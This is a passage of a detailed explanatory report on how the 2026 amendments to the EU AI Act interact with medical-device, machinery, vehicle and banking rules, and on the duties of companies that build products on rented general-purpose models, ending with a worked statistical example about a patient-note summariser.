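ISO/IEC 42001 isn't a harmonised standard, so the Court of Justice has no similar role in interpreting it. A national court might have to interpret it in a contract dispute, but its ruling would bind only the parties and wouldn't change the standard.

Going to court is slow. The X-ray company would normally have to wait for a decision it could challenge, such as an order to stop selling, and then sue in a national court. If that court referred a question to the Court of Justice, the answer would usually take more than a year. Official guidance comes sooner but isn't binding.

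### When a specific law prevails over a general one

When two laws conflict, lawyers traditionally apply *lex specialis*, the rule that the more specific law prevails over the more general one. ISO's rule for management-system standards works in the opposite direction, since a sector standard may not contradict the generic standard it builds on. *Lex specialis* applies to laws, so a company can't use it to prefer ISO 14971 to ISO/IEC 42001, and certainly not to prefer a detailed standard to a general law.

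A specific law overrides a general one only where the two truly contradict each other, and only on that point. If lawmakers have written their own rule for resolving the conflict, that rule takes precedence. The AI Act contains several such rules, and the 2026 amendments gave the Commission a power to limit overlapping duties.

The two laws must also have the same rank. A national law on AI in radiology couldn't override the AI Act by being more specific, because EU law takes precedence over national law. Detailed rules that the Commission adopts under an EU law can't contradict that law unless the law allows the rules to amend it.

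The rule that the more specific law prevails is hardest to apply when each law is more specific in a different way. Device law is more specific about medical products, and the AI Act is more specific about AI. If the two conflicted over how a company must document the retraining of a medical model, either could count as the more specific law. A court would probably examine the purpose of both provisions and try to interpret them so that the company could comply with both.

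### An order of precedence for companies

A company can apply the following order once it has confirmed that it can't meet both requirements:

1. The law, including any standard that a law makes compulsory. Between two laws, check their rank first, then any rule written for the conflict, then which is more specific.
2. The conditions of an approval, such as the version of the device that the notified body assessed.
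3. Contracts with customers and suppliers, as far as they are lawful.
4. Standards that an authority has formally recognised under the law in question.
5. Other standards. For the safety of a product, the sector standard should normally come before ISO/IEC 42001. For the way the company organises its use of AI, ISO/IEC 42001 may be the better guide.
6. The company's own policies, which it can rewrite.

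The first three levels reflect legal obligations, while the order of the last three is a practical recommendation. For example, a company that departs from a recognised standard to honour a contract loses the presumption of conformity for the affected requirements, so renegotiating the contract may be cheaper.

The order can't resolve a conflict between two countries. If the FDA approved one version of the X-ray tool and the European notified body would accept only another, no common authority could choose between them. The company would have to sell two versions or find a third that satisfied both.

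It also doesn't resolve conflicts when two sector standards apply to the same function. Suppose a carmaker sells a seat sensor that detects a heart attack and makes the car pull over. If the sensor is a medical device, ISO 14971 and ISO 26262 could both be relevant. A more sensitive setting would save more drivers who have heart attacks but cause more unnecessary stops on busy roads. Neither standard has a rule for weighing the driver's life against other road users' lives, and neither committee can decide for the other. The carmaker would have to choose a setting, explain its reasons in both safety files, and persuade both the notified body and the vehicle approval authority to accept it.

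## When do EU product rules take the place of the AI Act?

A product law can take the place of the AI Act in two ways. For products in Section A of Annex I, the European Commission can limit individual duties under the Act if the product law already protects people at least as well. Lawmakers can also move an entire product law to Section B, where almost none of the Act applies directly and the product law has to supply its own AI rules. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted in June 2026, created the first option and moved the machinery law to Section B. Medical devices stayed in Section A, but a separate reform of device law could still move them to Section B.

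The two options differ most if the Commission does nothing. Under Section A, the AI Act's duty still applies, so a company may do some work twice. Under Section B, the duty doesn't apply until someone writes it into the product law, so people may lack a protection until then.

### Limiting the Act's duties one at a time

The new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which contain most of what a provider of high-risk AI has to do. Two conditions apply:

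- The product law must protect health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the AI Act requirement in question.
- The limit must not reduce the overall level of protection under the AI Act.

By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts (detailed rules that supplement a law) that specify which AI systems benefit, which duties it is limiting, by how much and on what conditions. Companies can't apply the test themselves, so for now the X-ray company has to plan for every duty.

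The second condition matters because of the word "or" in the first. Device law requires manufacturers to control risks to patients' health, arguably as strictly as Article 9 of the AI Act does, but it has much less on discrimination. The Commission could argue that equal protection of health satisfies the first condition. But dropping Article 9 altogether would reduce protection against discrimination, which the second condition forbids. The Commission could still limit Article 9 to the risks that device law doesn't cover.

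The first condition also compares the Act only with what the product law requires. ISO 14971 may be stricter than the law on some points, but that wouldn't count, because a manufacturer doesn't have to use it.

For the X-ray tool, a plausible outcome might look like this:

| AI Act duty | Nearest rule in device law | Room for a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Risk management for health and safety | The health and safety part |
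| Data and bias (Article 10) | General rules on clinical evidence | Little |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | A detailed technical file | Most of it |
| Automatic event logs (Article 12) | No explicit equivalent | None |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | General rules on safe design and use | Some, but easy to dispute |
| Quality management (Article 17) | A detailed quality system | Most of it, apart from the parts specific to AI |

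If the Commission judged the duties this way, the X-ray company would mainly have less paperwork, because device law covers least the duties on data and logs, which require the most engineering effort.

Some duties are outside this power, including those in Article 26 on deployers, Article 72 on monitoring after sale and Article 73 on serious incidents. Article 73(10) already limits what device makers must report under the AI Act to breaches of fundamental rights, because device law requires them to report deaths and serious injuries.

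Parliament and the Council each have three months to block a delegated act and can extend this by another three. If the Commission adopted one on the last permitted day, the act could take effect between early November 2027 and early February 2028. That would leave device makers at least six months before the high-risk rules start on 2 August 2028. The regulation sets no consequence for missing the deadline, so if the Commission were late, the duties would start in full.

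### Standards, guidelines and assessors that serve both laws

Three other tools leave the duties as they are and try to reduce the work of meeting them.

| Tool | Purpose | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Joint standards, Article 40(2) | One standard for complying with the AI Act and a product law | The Commission must request them "without undue delay" |
| Guidelines, Article 96(1)(g) | Advice on combining documents, risk management and quality systems | 1 August 2027 |
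| Single application, Article 28(8) | One procedure for an assessor seeking authority under both laws | Existing notified bodies must apply by 28 January 2028 |

Joint standards could help companies most. The X-ray company could follow one standard on testing, for example, and authorities would have to presume that it met both laws on that subject. But according to the recitals (the explanatory part of the regulation), joint standards should build on standards that the Commission has already cited under each law. For the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management is the only standard cited so far. A joint standard on training data would therefore have to wait for an ordinary AI Act standard on the same subject, and the ordinary standards are already years late. The standards bodies may also deliver other documents, which would bring no presumption of conformity.

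The guidelines will cover three existing provisions of the AI Act. Article 8(2) lets a company combine its AI Act testing and documents with those for the product law, Article 9(10) does the same for risk management, and Article 17(3) does so for the quality system. The Commission's deadline for publishing the guidelines is one day before its deadline for the delegated acts. If it waited until both deadlines, companies would get advice on combining certain duties the day before they learned which duties the Commission was limiting.

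The regulation is inconsistent about why companies need this help. Recital 37 says the AI Act complements the product laws without duplicating them, but recital 5 justifies the delegated acts by the need to minimise duplication, and recital 42 acknowledges that the AI Act and machinery law might overlap. The wording seems to preserve both sides of the political argument. Recital 37 is right about bias and unpredictable model behaviour, which most product laws hardly mention, but it is much less convincing about technical files and quality systems.

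Article 28(8) helps the notified bodies that assess products rather than the manufacturers. A notified body could apply once for authority under both device law and the AI Act, but only if the product law also provides for a single procedure. Its AI Act designation would cover every Section A law for which it was already designated.

Some notified bodies might have to stop assessing AI devices in early 2028. Under Article 43(3), bodies already designated under a product law can assess AI without a separate AI Act designation, as long as authorities have checked that they meet certain requirements, such as those on independence and competence. The article only requires them to apply for the designation by 28 January 2028, but recital 18 describes their interim power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. If the power ends then, a body that applied on time but was still waiting for a decision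 in February 2028 would lose it. The X-ray company needs a notified body to sell its tool, so it should ask its notified body when it plans to apply.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, can already take the place of the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions counts as meeting those requirements too. The 2026 amendments repeat this rule in the AI Act to make it easier to find. The rule could help the maker of a connected toy, but not the X-ray company, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices.

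### How machinery moved to Section B

Suppose a company makes a box-packing robot arm that uses AI to stop when a worker comes near. The AI is a safety component, so it is high-risk if the machine needs an outside assessment. Under the original AI Act, the company would have had to comply with both the Act and machinery law.

The 2026 amendments moved the machinery regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, to Section B. In return, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the essential health and safety requirements in that regulation's Annex III. These additions must reflect the AI Act's relevant technical requirements and its articles on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028, the day the high-risk rules start for products in Section A.

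This commitment is much firmer than the one for cars, which has no deadline. The Commission must also ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. But it decides which requirements are "relevant", and it has to fit them into a list about health and safety. If the robot's camera often failed to detect workers in wheelchairs, the problem would clearly belong in that list. It is much less clear where a rule would go if factories could use the same camera to record how long each worker was away from the line, because the risk would be to privacy.

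The new requirements don't have to include Article 26 of the AI Act either. That article would have required the factory using the robot to assign trained people to oversee the AI, keep its logs for at least six months, and inform workers and their representatives before using it. Machinery law mainly covers the companies that make and sell machines, so the factory will have such duties only if another law, such as one on workplace safety, imposes them.

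The amendments also let machine builders follow the AI Act's harmonised standards or common specifications until the Commission has cited standards or adopted common specifications for AI in machinery. Authorities must then presume that the machine meets the corresponding AI requirements of machinery law. Machine builders therefore don't have to wait for a second set of standards when the first is already late. For now, though, EN 18286 is the only standard they could use, and because it covers quality management, following it can't show that the robot's training data was good enough.

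Trade unions object that standards cannot replace missing law, and this objection would be hard to answer if the Commission missed its deadline. A presumption of conformity is useful only if there is a legal requirement to conform to. If Annex III still had no new AI requirements in August 2028, machine builders could follow the AI Act standards voluntarily, but no authority could order a builder that didn't to check its training data as the AI Act would have required. Machinery law's general safety rules would still prohibit selling a plainly dangerous robot, but the authority might discover the danger only after an accident.

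The Commission should adopt the new requirements by early April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline, since Parliament and the Council have two months to object and can extend this to four. Machine builders will need the requirements much earlier, because a company can't redesign a robot and have it assessed in a few weeks.

The case for a single rulebook is also strong. The robot company can read one law, prepare one technical file and deal with assessors who know machines. People who know machines can also write better rules for them. A general requirement that a person be able to stop an AI system may suit a loan model, but a machinery rule can specify how to stop safely, so that a robot arm doesn't drop a heavy load on someone when a worker presses the stop button.

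However, while moving machinery gives machine builders one fewer set of rules to follow, it gives some suppliers one more. A supplier might sell the same person detector for robot arms, lifts and cars. Before the change, it would have had to follow the AI Act for robot arms and lifts, and vehicle law for cars. Now robot arms have their own version of the AI rules, while the AI Act still applies to lifts and vehicle law still applies to cars.

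### How medical devices stayed in Section A

The Commission made two different proposals for medical devices within four weeks. On 19 November 2025 it presented the package that led to the 2026 amendments. According to MedTech Europe (2026), the medical technology industry's trade association, that proposal would delay the high-risk rules for devices but still apply the AI Act to them directly.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), issued on 16 December, aims to simplify device law and would also amend Annex I of the AI Act to move devices to Section B. Amand-Eeckhout's *Medical devices* (2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, explains that an official evaluation found that the existing device rules caused unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks. The AI change was therefore part of a wider attempt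 to make device law cheaper to comply with.

Parliament went further on 26 March 2026, when it voted to delete Section A and move all of its laws to Section B, according to IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*, a summary by a Portuguese innovation institute. The move would have included the laws on medical devices, in vitro diagnostics, toys, lifts and radio equipment.

The Council wanted device makers to comply with both laws, and MedTech Europe acknowledges that the Council's position prevailed. The provisional agreement in May 2026 kept devices in Section A. Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June, replacing its March amendments (European Parliament, 2026). Parliament had voted to move twelve laws, but only the machinery law was moved. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, fixed start dates replaced the Commission's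 original idea of starting the rules once a certain condition had been met.

Raposo has criticised the reform for mainly buying time. This is fair for device makers, who gained a year in July 2026 but are still waiting for the Commission to produce nearly everything else that could reduce their work. The criticism fits machinery less well, because the amendments changed which law applies. The extra time also has some value while most of the standards are missing.

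In the spring, MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* presented the delay as urgent, warning that the original high-risk obligations would apply as written unless lawmakers adopted the amendments before 2 August 2026. The amendments came into force six days before that date. But the original start date for medical devices was a year later, so the deadline was more pressing for a bank with a credit-scoring model than for most of the association's members.

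### Double work or lost safeguards?

MedTech Europe's best argument is that Parliament's March position would have kept the AI safeguards and changed only how companies prove they have them. The association lists human oversight, transparency, robustness, data governance and logging. Notified bodies that already specialise in medical devices would check them all under device law. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, also objects to duplicate work.

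The X-ray company does face some double work. It has to track two legal texts that define harm differently, match its documents to both, and rely on a notified body that needs authority under both. But the Act already allows one conformity assessment, one set of technical documents and one quality system. The remaining work is partly duplication and partly work required by new safeguards, such as examining miss rates for different groups of patients. Neither trade association's argument justifies dropping those safeguards, and MedTech Europe defends keeping them.

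The opposing argument is that AI devices would still be labelled "high-risk" but would have no meaningful high-risk obligations. Health Action International, which campaigns on access to medicines, gave Parliament this warning in its March 2026 brief *Medical AI at Risk*. The group also considers trust in the safety of these systems a precondition for their use. A hospital that doubts whether anyone has checked an AI tool may not buy it, which would hurt manufacturers too.

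Testing organisations agree with Health Action International. TIC Council, which represents them internationally, warns of lost safeguards. In a September 2026 press release, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, the German association of testing companies, TÜV-Verband, opposed using the reform of device law to take devices out of the AI Act. These organisations' members earn money from assessments, and MedTech Europe's members would save money from fewer requirements. These interests are a reason to check both sides' arguments against the law.

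### What would stop applying, and until when?

Article 2(2) supports Health Action International on the narrow legal point, because it leaves only a few of the Act's provisions in force for Section B products. The X-ray tool would remain high-risk under Article 6(1), but none of the Act's technical requirements would apply to it directly. Some provisions on supervised test environments would also apply once device law included those requirements. IPN's summary of the March amendments says that only the relevant AI Act provisions would apply, which suggests that more of the Act would apply than actually would.

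MedTech Europe could still be right in practice if device law contained equivalent requirements. The table shows what would happen if devices moved and nobody added requirements to device law.

| Subject | Devices in Section A | Devices in Section B, with no additions to device law |
|---|---|---|
| Injury to patients | Both laws | Device law |
| Bias in the data | Specific duties to look for it and act on it | General safety and performance rules, plus anti-discrimination law |
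| Event logs | Required | Only if needed for safety |
| Human oversight | Specific design requirements | General rules on safe design and use |
| The hospital's own duties | Oversight, monitoring and keeping logs | Mostly national law |
| Outside assessment | The notified body checks both laws | The notified body checks device law |

The main protection against physical harm would remain, because the X-ray company would still need a risk file, a clinical evaluation and a notified body's approval. If the tool missed far more collapsed lungs in patients over 80, a good assessor might still find the problem under device law. But the company would no longer have a specific duty to look for such differences, and the hospital would no longer have an EU duty to have trained staff oversee the tool. So "no meaningful obligations" is accurate for the AI Act but too strong for all the rules that apply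 to the device.

Article 2(2) could also remove duties outside the high-risk rules. The AI Act normally requires chatbot makers to let people know that they are talking to a machine. Read literally, Article 2(2) would exempt the maker of a high-risk medical chatbot in Section B from this duty, but not the maker of a low-risk one. A court might reject that odd result, but lawmakers could avoid the question by changing the text when moving devices to Section B.

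If the move happened before August 2028, it wouldn't interrupt any high-risk duties, because none would have started. Any gap would begin on 2 August 2028 and last until device law had its own AI requirements. Lawmakers set a deadline meant to prevent such a gap for machinery but set none for vehicles, so a gap there could last indefinitely. The most important detail of the device reform is therefore whether it follows the machinery example or the vehicle one. Patients would lose little if the reform included a deadline and a list of duties like those for machinery, but a duty merely to take the AI Act into account would guarantee them much less.

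The gap would also open gradually. A move to Section B would at first mainly affect new and redesigned devices, because of the relief for products already on sale.

The reform could weaken the AI rules even if devices stayed in Section A. A medical device is high-risk under Article 6(1) only if it needs an outside assessment, and manufacturers normally don't need a notified body for devices in the lowest class. If lawmakers moved some AI software into that class, it would no longer be high-risk under the AI Act. The two parts of the debate are therefore hard to separate. MedTech Europe relies on notified bodies to protect patients under device law, which is less reassuring if the same reform gives those bodies less to check.

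### The health committee's vote of 3 December 2026

On 3 December 2026, Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on the device reform, which Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* describes as a plan to simplify approval. The committee kept most of the Commission's proposal, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. On the same day, TÜV-Verband warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. This suggests that the committee kept the move to Section B, but doesn't show whether it also set a deadline for putting AI requirements into device law.

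The committee's position can't become law until Parliament and the Council agree on a text, and only seven months ago the Council insisted that device makers comply with both laws. In late November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) announced a parliamentary vote on the reform for December, but even a vote by the full Parliament would come before any agreement with the Council.

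Until the law changes, the X-ray company should plan to meet both laws by 2 August 2028. It can start with work that would be useful under either section. Comparing miss rates between groups of patients improves the device's risk file, and event logs make it easier to investigate a missed collapsed lung. The company has less reason to spend money now on matching every document to the AI Act, because the guidelines and delegated acts due in August 2027 could change which duties apply and how to combine them.

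## What do companies building on general-purpose models do?

The X-ray company trained its own model, so it knows which images it used and can repeat any test. Many other companies rent a general-purpose model from a firm such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Their software sends text or images to the model through an application programming interface (API) and uses the output. The firm that supplies the model therefore owns an important part of the product and can change it or switch it off.

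Medical device, vehicle and credit rules all depend on what a product is for, but the maker of a general-purpose model usually declares no medical, driving or credit purpose. The AI Act defines an AI system's "performance" as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. A model without a specific purpose has no performance in this sense, only scores on general tests. The company that builds on the model must declare a purpose and take responsibility for it, although it knows far less about the model than the maker does.

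Suppose a company sells hospitals software that uses a rented language model to condense each patient's record into one page, which a doctor reads before choosing a treatment. If the page leaves out a penicillin allergy, the doctor may prescribe penicillin.

### How each sector admits an outside component

In IEC 62304, software of unknown provenance includes generally available software that nobody developed for use in a medical device, and older software without adequate development records. A general-purpose model fits the first description well. The standard allows such components, but for software that could injure someone, the device maker has to:

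- specify what the component must do and how well
- record its name, maker and exact version
- check any list of known faults that its maker has published for that version, if a failure could contribute to a hazard
- plan for upgrades and for the day the component becomes obsolete

The hospital supplier can write the specification alone. Recording the version is harder, because the vendor might change the filters or hidden instructions around the model without changing its name. The list of faults is the weakest part, because a language model's faults are mostly tendencies, such as overlooking details in the middle of a long document. A maker of ordinary software can report a specific fault, such as a crash when a date is missing. The closest substitute for the list is the "model card" or "system card" that model makers publish, with test results and known weaknesses. A card may report how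 often the model invents facts when answering general questions, but it is unlikely to include the rate for Dutch cardiology letters.

ISO 13485 requires a device maker, where applicable, to have a written agreement that the supplier of a purchased component will notify it before making any change that could affect whether the component still meets the device maker's specification.

In the car industry, ISO 26262 lets a supplier develop a part as a "safety element out of context", without knowing which vehicle it will go into. The supplier writes down its assumptions. For a pressure sensor in a brake system, these might include the required safety level, the temperature range and how fast the rest of the car reacts to an error signal. The carmaker later checks each assumption against the real vehicle. If one is wrong, the carmaker has to change the part or the vehicle, or show that the difference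 doesn't matter.

This is the best template of the three for general-purpose models because it explicitly allows for a product with no defined purpose. A model maker could state that it assumes a person checks every output within a minute and that no input exceeds 50 pages. But the makers of general-purpose models don't normally develop them to an automotive safety level or state such assumptions, so a carmaker has nothing to check against its vehicle. ISO 26262 also has a procedure for qualifying existing software, but it requires a specification of how the software behaves, and a description such as "answers questions on any subject" is too vague to test.

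A carmaker can often avoid the problem by keeping the model away from safety decisions. Suppose a voice assistant can operate the lights. The driver says "it's too bright in here", meaning the dashboard, and the model sends a command to turn off the headlights on a dark road. A small conventional program between the model and the car could block that command whenever the car is moving at night. Engineers can specify and test this program under ISO 26262 without having to prove that the model interprets drivers' requests correctly. This would not be enough if the model steered the car, because no equally simple program could recognise every dangerous steering command.

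Banking rules focus on the supplier as much as on the component. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a bank's contract for an outside IT service must describe the service. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also let the bank inspect and audit the supplier, require the supplier to report developments that could seriously affect the service, and provide a transition period for leaving. The detailed rules let the bank use a supplier's certificates as part of its checks, but for critical or important functions it may not rely on them alone over time.

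A bank that uses a language model to summarise applicants' bank statements can at least test it easily by comparing a sample of summaries with the statements. The right to audit is less useful in practice. A small bank is one of many customers of a large model maker and has little power to negotiate, so it will probably receive the same audit reports as everyone else.

| Information needed | Who needs it | What makers of general-purpose models usually supply |
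|---|---|---|
| Exact version | All three sectors | A dated or numbered version, but not always details of the filters around it |
| Known faults and limits | All three sectors | General descriptions and test results |
| Assumed safety level and conditions | Carmakers | Nothing comparable |
| Test results for the intended purpose | All three sectors | Little, because the vendor doesn't know the purpose |
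| Notice of changes | Device makers and banks | Notice before a version is retired; for smaller changes it depends on the contract |
| Access for inspection | Banks | Mostly certificates and audit reports |

Microsoft publishes "transparency notes" that describe what its Azure models can do, their limitations, and the choices that influence how they behave. A device maker could use such a note to decide what to test, but would still have to do the testing.

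### When a company becomes the provider

The hospital supplier is a provider under the AI Act's ordinary definition, because it develops a new system around the model and sells it under its own name. Article 25(1) covers companies that take over an existing system. For general-purpose AI, the most important case is a change of purpose. If a hospital buys a general chat assistant and gives it standing instructions to rank emergency patients, the hospital turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one and becomes its provider, even if its staff wrote no code. The hospital's position is less clear if one doctor asks the assistant which patient to treat first, since the hospital itself hasn't changed the purpose.

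The company that first sold the assistant then stops being the provider of that specific system, but it has to help the hospital. Under the amendments that the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted in 2026, this help includes documentation, information about known failure modes and technical access, as far as they are relevant. The failure modes might include a tendency to agree with whatever the nurse suggests. Technical access might mean a fixed version of the assistant and enough capacity to run thousands of test cases. The hospital probably could not demand the training data or the model's parameters, because the text covers only access that the hospital can reasonably expect, and Article 25(5) protects trade secrets.

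One sentence in the terms of service that clearly rules out high-risk use might free the vendor from this duty. A vendor that wants hospitals and banks as customers has a commercial reason to leave it out, so the exception will probably matter most with vendors that have no interest in these sectors.

The hospital supplier probably cannot use Article 25(2), because it applies to whoever first put an AI *system* on the market, and the supplier is renting a *model*, which the Act treats separately. The supplier's rights come from two other provisions. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required makers of new general-purpose models to give companies that build on them documentation about the model's capabilities and limitations, though many open-source models are exempt. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a part of it must specify in a written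 agreement what information, technical access and other help the provider will get. The 2026 amendments explicitly added AI models to the list of parts.

The agreement must let the provider "fully comply" with the Act. For the note tool, it could specify the version, how much notice the vendor gives before retiring it, and how quickly the vendor will report a newly found weakness. Companies that offer free and open-source tools to the public don't need such an agreement, but this exemption excludes general-purpose models. A supplier that downloads an open model would therefore seem to need an agreement with the model's developer, who may not know the supplier exists. Renting the same model from a hosting company might solve this, because the host would then be supplying the model and could sign the agreement.

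The exception for vendors that rule out high-risk use applies only to Article 25(2), so it doesn't exempt them from Article 25(4). But the vendor doesn't have to accept the supplier as a customer. If the supplier used the model against the vendor's terms, it would still have all the duties of a provider, but it would have no agreement and could lose access at any time.

Breaches of Article 25(2) or 25(4) can now lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for smaller companies). The new wording has been in force since July 2026, but the duties in Article 25 start only with the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 for credit scoring and August 2028 for medical devices. Until then, the supplier gets only the help in its contract and whatever documentation Article 53 entitles it to. Even after that, the Commission could limit Article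 25 for devices, because the delegated acts due in August 2027 may cover it. Article 25 doesn't apply to high-risk AI in cars, so carmakers have to obtain everything by contract.

Two authorities may have a role if the note tool goes wrong. The AI Office has sole responsibility for many systems built by the developer of the underlying model. That responsibility does not cover AI in products listed under Annex I, or systems from financial institutions that financial supervisors oversee. A national authority would therefore supervise the note tool, while the AI Office would supervise the model. The national authority might order the tool's supplier to fix an error that only the model's developer could explain.

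### What the model makers' certificates cover

Five large vendors say they hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates: Anthropic (2025), OpenAI (*Security & privacy*), Microsoft (*ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview*), Google Cloud (*ISO/IEC 42001*) and AWS, Amazon's cloud business. They describe the certificates' scope quite differently.

| Company | Published scope |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its AI management system; the certificate appears among the credentials for commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API |
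| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI products and models, in its role as AI producer and AI provider |
| Microsoft | Azure AI Foundry Models (including Azure OpenAI models), Security Copilot, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat |
| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
| Amazon | Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe |

A buyer can't always tell from public pages whether a certificate covers the service it wants. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) confirms that Anthropic has a certificate but describes only the standard, not the products. OpenAI's description is broad, but its *Product compliance status* (2026), a July table of products, lists only security and privacy audits for its business products and has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists four ISO standards on security and privacy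 but not ISO/IEC 42001. These omissions don't mean that the certificate excludes these products. The hospital supplier should ask for the certificate itself and the statement of applicability.

Companies that build on these models also get certified. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) covers Automation Anywhere, which sells software that automates office work. Its scope includes the company's own models and those the company accesses through Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and it lists the company as both an AI provider and an AI user. The certificate also states that it "shall in no way imply" that the company's products are certified, and it bars the company from putting the certification mark on them.

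The vendors are fairly open that little of their certification passes to customers, though their marketing suggests more. Microsoft advertises its Azure certificate as a way for customers to inherit governance controls. But its overview of the Microsoft 365 certificate says that customers seeking their own certificate can use Microsoft's as evidence, but an assessor must still examine their organisation and implementation. Amazon's FAQ on ISO/IEC 42001 says a customer isn't "automatically certified by association", although certification may become easier. Amazon also has a guide that matches the standard's clauses and controls to its cloud services, which Javid, an Amazon consultant, recommends as a way to automate evidence collection. This could reduce the hospital supplier's paperwork if it wanted its own certificate.

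Microsoft 365 Copilot shows that a product can stay certified when its underlying models change. It was first certified in March 2025 and passed again in 2026 with no non-conformities, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*. Between the two audits, Microsoft made GPT-5 the default model and added Anthropic's Claude models as an option. CentrumXP's *Microsoft 365 Copilot przeszedł kluczowy audyt bezpieczeństwa z doskonałym wynikiem*, a Polish report on the audit, adds that business customers can turn other companies' models on or off without rebuilding the management system.

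This is acceptable because the certificate covers the management system, and Microsoft reviews the security and privacy of outside model providers before adding their models. But those reviews wouldn't show whether a new model leaves more allergies out of a summary. A device maker would have to test for that before selling the changed device.

### What usage policies allow in health and finance

The hospital supplier may build its tool only if the vendor's usage policy allows it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* doesn't exclude any industry. It has prohibitions for everyone, additional requirements for high-risk uses, and guidelines for certain other uses such as chatbots and products for minors. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* summarizes a version it dates to 12 November 2026. It describes the high-risk requirements as review by a qualified person, disclosure that AI is involved, and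 independent safety controls. These requirements apply to recommendations in areas including medicine, credit and insurance.

These requirements may not apply to the note tool, because only doctors would read its summaries. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* says the requirements cover outputs shown to consumers, not dealings between businesses, but the supplier should check whether the policy still has this limit. A doctor reads every summary in any case, but can't notice a missing allergy from the summary alone.

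Google's terms for developers are much stricter. Its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* ban use in clinical practice, for medical advice, or in any manner that requires approval from a medical device regulator, so the supplier couldn't build its tool on this API. ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service* also lists safety-critical uses as prohibited, which would exclude a system that steers a car. A company that gets a Gemini model through Google Cloud has a different contract, and the supplier would have to read that one before ruling out the model.

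The policies also affect what a vendor must do under Article 25(2) when a customer takes over one of its systems. A ban like Google's comes close to a clear statement that customers must not turn the system into a medical device, but the part about clinical use does not cover credit scoring. Anthropic's policy allows high-risk uses under certain conditions, so it would be hard to read as ruling them out.

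Some model makers now sell health care products directly, which makes their claim to declare no medical purpose less convincing. OpenAI's July 2026 table includes ChatGPT for Healthcare, a workspace with "trusted clinical search" that supports compliance with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. A tool for searching medical literature probably isn't a medical device. But sales materials count towards the intended purpose, so OpenAI could become a device maker if its advertising promised that the tool could suggest a diagnosis for a particular patient. A sentence in the terms of service would then be a weak defence.

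None of these policies is evidence that a model is good enough for a medical task. Anthropic, for instance, monitors for prohibited uses to enforce its policy, but an incomplete summary written for an authorised customer isn't a prohibited use.

### A tool that summarises patient notes

The hospital supplier must first decide what purpose to declare for the tool. If it sells the tool to help doctors choose a treatment, the tool is a medical device that a notified body must assess, and it is also high-risk under the AI Act. Calling it an administrative aid that saves typing could keep it outside device law, but only if that claim matches the instructions, the advertising and what the software does. A tool that selects which parts of a record the doctor will read does more than store text. Suppose the supplier therefore declares the medical purpose.

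| Evidence | From the vendor | From the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the model | Version name and retirement date | A record of the version, its settings and the instructions sent with each request |
| Known weaknesses | Model card and notices of new problems | An analysis of how each weakness could harm a patient |
| Training data | A general description | Proof that the test records represent the hospitals' patients |
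| Accuracy | General test results | Tests on real records, checked by doctors |
| Management of AI | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and statement of applicability | Its own ISO 13485 quality system and an evaluation of the vendor |
| Security and privacy | Audit reports and a data processing agreement | Removal of unnecessary patient details and control over who can use the tool |
| Failures in use | Help with investigations, if the agreement provides for it | Monitoring, complaint handling and reports to authorities |

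The supplier has to produce the evidence that most directly concerns patients. Suppose its risk file requires 95% confidence that, when a patient has a serious drug allergy, the tool omits it from fewer than 2% of summaries. The supplier collects 1,000 records of patients with such an allergy and has doctors compare each summary with the record. The model omits the allergy eight times, or 0.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4% to 1.6%, so the tool passes.

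A year later, the vendor announces that it will retire this version in six months. Developers can usually "pin" a version so their software keeps using it, but only until the vendor switches it off. The supplier runs the 1,000 records through the successor, which scores better on nearly every general test. The new model gets six of the eight earlier failures right but omits the allergy in 17 other records, bringing the total to 19 failures.

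| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies omitted | 8 of 1,000 | 19 of 1,000 |
| Rate | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.4% to 1.6% | 1.2% to 2.9% |
| Below 2% with enough confidence? | Yes | No |

The new measured rate is still under 2%, but the true rate could be almost 3%. The difference between the versions is also unlikely to be due to chance. If both were equally good, the 23 records on which they disagree would split 6 to 17 or more unevenly only about 3% of the time.

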